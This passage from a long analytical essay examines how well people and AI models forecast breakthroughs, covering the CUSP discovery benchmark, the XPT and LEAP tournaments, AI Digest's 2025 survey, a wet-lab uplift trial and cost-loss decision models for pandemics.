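The result seems solid. When Maillart and colleagues repeated the work in robotics, advanced materials and neural implants, and tested it only on 2022 and 2023, the AUC stayed between 0.95 and 0.97. But in longer-range predictions, the most useful clue was whether the two concepts were already linked. Some of the program's success therefore comes from predicting that existing links will last, which is much easier than predicting new ones.

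It was also worse at predicting how strong a link would become. In the main test, more than 85% of its one-year forecasts came within 10% of the true figure. In the test on 2022 and 2023, which is closer to real forecasting, between 8% and 16% of its forecasts came that close, depending on the field and how far ahead it looked.

Even with a high AUC, most of the flagged pairs can be wrong. Suppose one pair in 1,000 becomes linked. A program with an AUC of 0.95, set to catch half of the pairs that become linked, would flag about 20 wrong pairs for each right one. If one new link in 1,000 then led to a breakthrough, only about one flagged pair in 21,000 would lead to one.

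These links are only possible precursors, and Maillart and colleagues leave it to later work to check whether the links lead to unusually influential papers. They did compare some forecasts with the views of experts in quantum technology, and the two agreed. That is reassuring about the program, but it doesn't show that the program can anticipate black swans, because experts don't expect those.

Fission would have been a hard case for this method. Chemists had long used barium to separate radium, and they were looking for radium in irradiated uranium, so papers already mentioned uranium and barium together. In December 1938, chemists changed their beliefs about how the two were connected, which a network that only counts shared mentions can't show.

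### Testing AI models on 4,760 discoveries

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can foresee particular results. They collected 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and lists of popular AI papers. A language model turned a summary of each advance into questions, which another model and human reviewers checked. In the resulting test, CUSP, models predict whether an advance will happen, which of four methods will achieve it and when it will appear. They also propose a method of their own.

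In one advance, researchers found that a certain type of drug acting on the same receptor as morphine strengthened pain relief in mice without further slowing their breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted that no one would show this by December 2025, but that someone would show an altered version of the result, in which the drugs did not strengthen pain relief. It also chose the wrong method from four options and predicted a date of November 2029, almost four years too late.

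The table shows the results for all six models. A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends, so only advances after that date can test foresight.

| Model | Choosing the method, after cutoff | Yes/no, after cutoff | Yes/no, before cutoff | Average date error, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 49% | 50% | 10 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 53% | 50% | 13 months late |
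| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 48% | 49% | 16 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 52% | – | 36 months late |
| GPT-OSS | 47% | 53% | 48% | 26 months late |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 43% | 45% | – | 5 months late |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% | |

The best model's 79% on methods is impressive, but picking from four options is much easier than proposing a method. In 1985 a physicist choosing between copper oxides and three other materials would have had a fair chance of being right, but hardly anyone would have thought of copper oxides without the list. When the models had to propose their own methods, GPT-5.4 again did best, but its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how well they matched the problem and the approach that worked.

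The yes/no scores were as poor for advances from before the cutoff, which the models could have read about in training, as for later ones. A test of foresight should become easier when the answer may be in the training data. The questions may be too detailed for the models to recognise the result, or the altered versions may be too close to the originals. So although the scores look like a complete failure of foresight, they can't show how much of the problem is a lack of it.

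Wu and colleagues add that a model that always answered no would have scored 57%. That comparison seems unfair, because 57% is the share of the yes/no questions that are altered versions (3,656 of 6,411), while the models' scores are averages that weight original and altered versions equally. On that measure, always answering no scores 50%.

They also tested whether published research contained useful signs of coming advances. For 500 of the advances, they let models search the web, first only for material from before the cutoff and then without restriction. For advances after the cutoff, the older material raised GPT-5.4's score on dates by 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrestricted search raised it by a further 0.44. Either the older material contained few signs of when these advances would come, or the model couldn't recognize them.

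In a small comparison on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same background material. But people took the test after the advances had been published, and some may have half-remembered the answers, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also one of the oldest models in the study, and the study doesn't cover newer models more capable than GPT-5.4.

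### Questions that start from the answer

The way CUSP selects advances could also explain why every model predicted dates that were too late. It includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so it leaves out any that the models predicted but that still haven't happened.

Suppose that in January 2024 a forecaster considers 1,000 possible advances, each equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. Her best single guess for each is January 2029, and on average she is exactly right. By the end of March 2026, about 225 of them have happened, on average in February 2025. A test using only those 225 would show that her guess was too late every time, by nearly four years on average. That is more than the average error of any model in the study. The models may be too cautious about dates, but this test can't distinguish caution from the effect of leaving out advances that haven't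 happened yet.

The yes/no questions have the same problem. In CUSP, the answer to 43% of them is yes because the writers started from published results. Someone who made up equally detailed claims about mice and morphine without knowing the results would rarely be right. GPT-5.4 answered no, citing the low base rate of such an exact finding, which would usually be a good reason.

The answer "no" is also less certain than it looks, because it means only that the original paper didn't support the altered claim. It isn't based on a literature search confirming that no other laboratory had shown it.

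The historical cases have an even stronger bias. People remember Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright because the events they doubted happened soon afterwards. Thousands of physicists and engineers must have dismissed ideas that never worked, but nobody collects their remarks. Anyone who judged experts by these three stories would conclude that they are always too pessimistic, yet the RAND experts who predicted permanent lunar bases were too optimistic.

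Maillart and colleagues partly avoid this bias because they score every pair of concepts, including those that never became linked. But their list of concepts comes from a modern catalogue, and nobody in 1990 could have known which ideas in quantum computing would later be important enough to have an entry.

LK-99 is the clearest of these cases because people wrote the question and traded on it before they knew the answer. But even then, they could write the question only after someone had announced the material.

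### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs questions chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on what happened later. Grant applications would be a good source, because each one describes what the applicants hope to achieve, and most of those aims will fail or be only partly met. Researchers could take 2,000 applications from a single year, turn each main aim into a question with a deadline five years away, and have the forecasters answer before any of the work begins.

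Forecasters would give probabilities instead of answering yes or no, and the organisers would score every question, including the many on which nothing happened. Besides the logarithmic score, the organisers would report an AUC, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't. For dates, each forecaster would give the probability of success by the end of each year, so that a late arrival would count as much as an early one.

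To find out which signs are useful, the organisers could give one group of forecasters only the base rate, a second the published papers, and a third the laboratories' unpublished results. The Wrights' story suggests the third group might do much better than the other two. If it did, a funder would gain more from visiting laboratories than from hiring better forecasters.

This would still miss breakthroughs that nobody had applied to work on. To measure how many the questions missed, a separate panel that hadn't seen them could list the most important advances in the same fields after five years. If the panel named 20 advances and the questions had covered 12, the other 8, or 40%, would belong in the catch-all. The panel might miss advances whose importance wasn't yet clear, so it would have to repeat the exercise later.

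Researchers could get a rougher answer sooner from old documents. They could collect the open problems listed in physics review articles from 1985, including those since forgotten, and put them to an AI model trained only on text from before that year. Superconductivity above 77 K might be on the list, but it would be one question among hundreds, and the answer to most of the others would be no.

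## How forecasters did on the AI advances of 2022 to 2026

In its 2022 tournament, the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute collected probabilities on 172 questions about technology and catastrophe. Several of the questions concerned advances in AI that have since happened. Researchers have also scored later rounds of AI forecasts, up to the autumn of 2026. Most of the forecasts were too low, but some were much too high.

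### The tournament and its 38 answers

The XPT's 169 experts and superforecasters made and discussed forecasts in four stages over four months, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

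The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four were about AI, and three of those were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

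| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

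In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, so their better AI forecasts may be partly due to optimism about their own field. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

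However, individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

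These average scores are of little use for judging whether forecasters can anticipate breakthroughs. Someone who predicted in October 2022 that nothing would change would have scored well on most of the questions while giving AI no chance of an Olympiad gold medal.

Short-run accuracy also didn't show whose views on long-run risks to trust, since the correlations between the two were all close to zero. Many of the questions couldn't have shown this anyway, because people who were worried about extinction and those who weren't had given much the same short-run forecasts.

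### What one surprise can show

We can measure surprise in bits. One bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads, and for an event that someone gave a probability p,

surprise in bits = log₂(1/p)

Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%, which makes its surprisal log₂(1/0.023) ≈ 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and log₂(1/0.086) ≈ 3.5 bits for the experts. By the superforecasters' estimate, the result was less likely than a fair coin landing heads five times in a row, but more likely than six.

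This doesn't prove that the superforecasters were wrong, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a probability distribution for each of 38 independent questions has about a 59% chance of seeing at least one result land in the top 2.3% of her distribution. It would be unfair to pick out that result afterward and call it a failure.

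A single surprise provides some evidence about which forecasts to trust. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, and the other group gave it 2.3%, so it was about 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecast. Someone who began with even odds on which group understood AI better should therefore move to about 79% for the experts.

It is harder to tell what was wrong with a forecast that gave the result too little. Imagine a forecaster in late 2022 whose median wait for an Olympiad gold is 11 years. Suppose the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two. The actual wait, about 2¾ years, was a quarter of her median, so it lies two standard deviations early and she gives it 2.3%. She could have raised this to 16% in two ways:

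- by halving her median wait to 5½ years, which moves the centre of her distribution
- by keeping the 11 years but making one standard deviation a factor of four, which widens it

A single result can't show whether forecasters put the centre of their range in the wrong place or made the range too narrow, but several results together can help. If the ranges were only too narrow, results should miss on both sides. All four AI results came out on the high side, which suggests that the forecasters put the centre too low. The climate questions had large misses in the other direction, so the two sets together suggest that the ranges were also too narrow.

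In either case, the organisers had described Olympiad gold and the forecasters had given it a probability, so they hadn't failed to imagine it. These results test whether people can put sensible odds on a breakthrough that somebody has already described. None of them came from the catch-all, so they don't cover the kind of black swan that Popper and MacIntyre had in mind.

### Why four misses count for less than four

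The four AI surprises add up to about 15 bits for the superforecasters and 9 bits for the experts. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters would have given all four results together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500. These odds make the forecasts look worse than they were, because the same general improvement in large language models raised all four results.

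An invented forecaster shows how much this matters. She gives a 10% chance to fast AI progress, under which each of four milestones has an 80% chance of being reached. She gives a 90% chance to slow progress, under which each has a 2% chance. For any one milestone, her probability is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8%

which is almost the same as the superforecasters' average. But her probability that AI reaches all four is

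0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.02⁴ ≈ 4.1%

This is a surprise of 4.6 bits. Someone who wrongly treated her forecasts as independent would calculate 13.4 bits. Her four misses came mostly from one mistake about the speed of AI progress.

Once the first milestone is reached, she should raise her probability for the second from 9.8% to about 66%. So a series of low forecasts made on the same day is weaker evidence against forecasters than a series made over several years, when they had time to correct themselves.

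Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores a year or more ahead. They expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Forecasts in a follow-up contest for 2023 were again too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's were the best calibrated.

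### A standing panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which included 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations.

The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, who is on the expert panel, had been more bullish than most, forecasting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

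LEAP also asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in all. The usual 95% interval for 5 out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%, so the score was a poor measure of how far AI had advanced. Even so, the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, at least 19 points above the median forecast.

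Another LEAP question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled people, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with an 80% success rate. On April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The experts' median implied that the record would double about every seven months, but it doubled within three weeks of the survey's opening.

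Medians also conceal how much panellists disagree. Murphy and colleagues find that differences between experts account for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. On whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and a quarter less than 30%. (The problems are seven famous questions in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.)

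The choice of average matters for an unlikely event. Suppose nine people give it 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 15, 30 and 40%. The median is 3% and the mean is 11%. If the event happens, the logarithmic score penalizes the median by 5.1 bits and the mean by 3.2. The mean scores slightly worse each time such an event doesn't happen, and nobody has enough resolved cases in AI to say which average is better.

### Questions with a fixed deadline

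Scoring forecasts before their deadlines can reveal underestimates of AI progress, but often not overestimates. AI could pass the experts' 2030 forecast for FrontierMath in 2026, showing that it was too low, but nobody can show that a 2030 forecast is too high until the end of 2030. The Olympiad question has the same problem because it asked in which year AI would reach gold level. If no system had done so by mid-2025, the question would probably still be open and missing from the 38 results. The CUSP test of AI models had a similar bias because it included only discoveries that had already happened.

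A fairer comparison comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, which collected forecasts from 421 people and asked only about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
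| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. That is much better than the XPT's forecasts, although forecasting one year ahead is also much easier than forecasting nearly three. Most of these forecasters followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Expecting this so soon doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because those who gave later dates did about as well, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports.

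Their knowledge of the latest models may have helped more. They correctly expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Months later, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026.

The other errors went in both directions. Respondents greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts had emphasised how hard the test was without extending the trend in scores. Others had expected companies to withhold high scores that might draw attention to their models' hacking skills.

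### Have forecasters caught up?

LEAP's panellists have, on average, raised their estimates of AI's impact. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on METR's measure, predicting 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts.

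Dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are harder to check. In the same spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. Because a median date implies a 50% chance by then, the two answers together give roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

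The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who published the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025. In 2026, two of them moved theirs earlier (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*). A long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly to the evidence, but revisions in both directions, like these, are no sign of bias.

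Changes in the median dates on Metaculus are even harder to interpret. Anyone can join the site, so a median can move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. LEAP avoids this problem by following the same people over time.

### A laboratory trial that forecasters overestimated

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI could help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. It randomly divided 153 people into two groups and gave them eight weeks and the necessary materials. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several large language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did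 Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the group with AI did slightly worse. There were about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the difference was well within what chance could produce.

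With numbers this small, some of the misses could be luck. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, as the median forecaster predicted, there would have been about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes. Luck is less likely to explain the misses for the AI group. Even if the true success rate had been 16%, the lowest of the median forecasts, there would have been less than a 1% chance of four or fewer successes.

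The superforecasters came closest this time and the virologists were furthest off. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result, and they found no statistically significant difference between the groups. But the trial counts against simply raising every forecast about AI, a correction that the benchmark results might suggest.

Another possible rule is that people underestimate what AI can do on tests and overestimate its effects in the world. The results for the laboratory trial and public concern fit this rule, but those for revenue don't. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. The laboratory trial found no such help,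 but it used models from mid-2025 and measured what people achieved in the lab, whereas a company's risk rating depends on its own tests and judgment.

After learning the result, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A forecaster can thus be wrong about how capable AI becomes or about its effects. LEAP now often separates these errors by asking for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Once researchers know how fast AI progressed, they can judge the forecast of its effects separately.

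### Steady progress or sudden jumps?

Todd says his forecasts were low mainly because AI had started to improve faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and AI stayed on the new one. He misjudged the slope of a trend, which can happen without any sudden jump.

The most striking miss in the AI Digest survey was on revenue. Measured in years of progress, as AI Impacts measures discontinuities, it was a jump of about a year or less. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many respondents expected that to double or triple in a year. It reached $30.4 billion. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, and growth at the same rate would have taken another five months to reach $30.4 billion. If revenue had been doubling every year, the result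 would have been 15 months ahead.

The rise in METR's record from 1.5 to 3.1 hours was also too small to be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump of at least ten years' progress. Even if the record had previously doubled only once a year, the rise would be about one year's progress. If the record doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump from 1.5 hours would multiply it by more than 100,000, and the next model would have to complete tasks that take a person about a century of full-time work. In a field that moves this fast, progress can badly surprise people without meeting AI Impacts' standard.

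Progress on FrontierMath looks less smooth. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24%. That multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 15, from 1:49 to about 1:3. The odds only doubled over the following year, then rose by a factor of about 23 in nine months.

Steady improvement can still produce uneven scores. If many problems on a test are about equally hard, a model that is slightly too weak will solve few of them and a slightly stronger one will solve most. Olympiad gold also has a threshold, which Google DeepMind's systems missed by one point in July 2024. By then a forecaster could have seen gold coming, much as someone who followed Soviet rockets could have foreseen the intercontinental missile. The XPT's forecasters could not take this result into account because their forecasts had closed in 2022.

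The strongest candidate for a real breakthrough is in mathematical research. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians haven't yet confirmed the proof, and Todd says formal validation could take several years. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The LEAP experts' median was 60% by 2040, or about 6% a year if the chance was constant. If the proof is correct, a solution about a year after that forecast was a surprise of roughly 4 bits, less than the Olympiad gold was for the superforecasters of 2022.

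It is hard to say whether this was also a jump in progress, because the number of Millennium problems solved by AI had been zero, and AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero. FrontierMath scores were the obvious second trend to watch, but FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd had expected a larger gap between solving those and having new ideas. A forecaster in 2025 could extend the FrontierMath trend but had no earlier case from which to estimate the score a model would need before it could do original research.

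## What forecasts can add to decisions about rare events

Many forecasts underestimated recent AI advances, but whether that matters depends on what people would have done with better forecasts. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and become valuable only by influencing decisions. Meteorologists have studied that influence for decades, using a simple model that also applies to events much rarer than storms.

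### When a better probability changes the choice

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L, and a precaution costing C would prevent it. If the disaster has probability p, the expected loss without the precaution is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when

p > C/L

A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, L, is worth taking when the probability of the event is above 10%. Most precautions would prevent only part of the damage, and for those L is the part they would prevent.

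Now suppose a government's advisers raise their estimate of a pandemic next year from 1% to 10%. The costs below are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if a pandemic comes | C/L | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile masks | $1 billion | $200 billion | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Build spare vaccine factories | $10 billion | $200 billion | 5% | No | Yes |
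| Close the borders for months | $100 billion | $400 billion | 25% | No | No |

The new estimate changes only the decision about vaccine factories. The factories cost $10 billion and, at a probability of 10%, prevent an expected $20 billion of losses, so the better forecast is worth $10 billion to the government. It is worth nothing for the decisions about masks and borders, even though the probability rose tenfold.

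According to *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023), the people who gain most from forecasts in this model are those whose C/L equals the base rate of the event. Someone with a much cheaper precaution should always take it, and someone with a much more expensive one should never take it, so neither needs a forecast. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, forecasts are most useful to people who can protect themselves for about a thousandth of what they would lose.

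Meteorologists can estimate the gain because they have thousands of past forecasts to check. Palmer and Richardson use a scale on which knowing only the base rate scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1. They calculate that the value of the European weather centre's probability forecasts doubled in 15 years. If perfect forecasts would save Europe €100 billion, for example, moving from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the savings from €10 billion to €20 billion. But these savings assume that everyone follows the rule.

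Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, drop that assumption and suppose that people act on a warning only with probability q. The expected gain from a warning is then

q × (pL − C)

If q is one half, every warning is worth half as much, but a forecaster should still warn whenever p is above C/L. If false alarms reduce q, however, each one makes later warnings less effective, so the forecaster should hold back some warnings that the simple rule would recommend.

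### The pandemic of 2020

Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done if briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. By the cost-and-loss rule, he should have taken the precautions costing between 1% and 10% of the loss they would prevent, such as the vaccine factories. They also ask whether he would have been more likely to act if he had known how accurate the briefers' past forecasts were.

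It is less clear that anyone could have justified the 10%. Tetlock and colleagues say that many warning signals grew stronger that autumn, but they don't say which. Konyndyk (2020), in *It's time for a 'no regrets' approach to coronavirus*, wrote that almost nobody outside China had heard of the illness at the beginning of January. Kay (2020), in *Coronavirus*, called this pandemic neither a black swan nor a low-probability event, and people did have good reason to expect a pandemic at some point. But they had good reason in 2015 too, so it gave a president no particular reason to act in 2019.

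By 23 January there was much more evidence, including more than 500 confirmed cases in five countries. That day, Chatham House's *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) advised concern but not panic. Three days later Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, called for drastic cuts in travel and social contact. They gave no probability of a pandemic, but argued that estimates of the virus's spread and fatality rate were probably too low, because people travelled more than in past epidemics, a few "superspreaders" could raise the average number of infections, and deaths lagged behind cases.

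They also argued that uncertainty about the virus was a reason to act, since it mostly made the danger worse. Some arithmetic supports this. Researchers at Imperial College London had estimated that each case infected 2.6 others on average, with a range from 1.5 to 3.5. At those rates, one case leads to about 14,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection under the middle estimate, 58 under the lowest and 276,000 under the highest. The average of these three results is nearly seven times the middle one.

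Norman and colleagues rejected cost-benefit analysis for risks that could ruin humanity. Humanity would probably survive taking such a risk once, but if it keeps taking it, its chance of surviving falls towards zero. With a 0.1% chance of ruin each time, the chance of surviving is 37% after 1,000 exposures and below 1% after 5,000. Under the rule, L is so large that C/L is close to zero, so almost any probability of ruin is high enough to justify acting. But this reasoning doesn't identify which outbreaks carry a 0.1% chance of ruin and which carry practically none, and a government that can't tell them apart would have to restrict travel for all of them.

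The forecasters who did give probabilities were too slow. According to Slate Star Codex, on 20 February 2020 superforecasters gave a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases a month later. At the time of the forecast, the World Health Organization had counted about 76,000, mostly in China, where the outbreak was slowing. By 20 March it had counted about 234,000. A government that relied on the forecast would have underestimated the danger but still had reason to buy masks. Many governments had prepared less than even that forecast would have justified.

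Norman and colleagues did better in this case because they recommended strong measures almost a month earlier, but one success doesn't establish a general rule. In 2003 SARS, a related virus, reached more than two dozen countries, and health workers stopped it largely by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Norman and colleagues thought mass infection would overwhelm those methods, and in 2020 it mostly did.

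Neither side quantified how well travel restrictions would work, which mattered as much as the chance of a pandemic. If restrictions cost $100 billion and would certainly prevent $2 trillion of losses, they are worth imposing above a 5% chance of a pandemic. If they have only a one in four chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* describes how forecasters can help with this kind of problem by estimating each policy's chance of success and comparing it with a forecast for doing nothing.

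### Updating on an early warning

Early-warning indicators of a disaster change the odds in the same way as signs of a coming breakthrough. An indicator that raises the estimated probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10% raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, so it must be 11 times as likely to appear when a pandemic is coming as when one isn't.

Suppose that a new lung disease spreading from person to person gives early warning of 66% of pandemics, but that such diseases also appear in 6% of years when no pandemic follows. That gives the required ratio, and

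odds after the warning = 1/99 × 66/6 = 1/9

so the probability is 10%. The government in the earlier table should then build its vaccine factories. It will see this warning about once every 15 years, and nine times out of ten no pandemic will follow. In a year without the warning, its estimate should fall to about 0.4%.

A second indicator of equal strength would raise the probability to 55% if it were independent of the first. If it only repeated the same hospital reports in another form, the probability should stay at 10%. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing indicators that are closely related to the outcome but not to each other. The indicators also have to be reasonably likely to occur. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase the risk of human extinction, but Karger and colleagues put its probability below 0.001%, so watching for it will almost never provide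 any information. Small naval clashes are much more likely, perhaps 1 to 10%, but they are weak evidence of a coming catastrophe.

Intelligence agencies have long used indicators. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes how American analysts in the early 1960s listed actions, such as large troop movements, that might precede a Soviet or Chinese attack. It also cites a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging which events would matter historically. This is evidence that people need help choosing indicators, but it doesn't show that probabilities would help them.

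### Breaking scenarios into questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining forecasts with scenarios, which are stories about how the future might go. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, promoted scenarios as a substitute for experience when no past case was similar enough. Scenarios can help people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss, but a detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. People may think a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more probable than a war with China from any cause, which can't be true because the second includes the first.

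Scoblic and Tetlock's method has four steps:

1. Planners choose the main uncertainties and write a scenario for each combination.
2. For each scenario, they look for events in the next few years that would be likelier if it were coming true.
3. They turn these events into questions precise enough that someone who knew the future could answer without asking for clarification.
4. Forecasters give probabilities and update them, and planners watch whether the answers for a scenario move together.

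Their example starts from a RAND report with four scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding". Signs of a triumphant China might include Chinese control of Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, by the end of 2020, or economic growth above 10% in 2023. A rising probability that China would control the island would be immediately useful to the US Navy, even if it was little help in predicting 2050.

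Neither event happened, but that is weak evidence against the scenario. Suppose growth above 10% had a 10% chance if China was on its way to triumph and a 1% chance otherwise. Someone who began with a 25% probability of triumph should lower it only to about 23% after seeing slower growth. Such questions are informative mainly when the answer is yes, which is rare.

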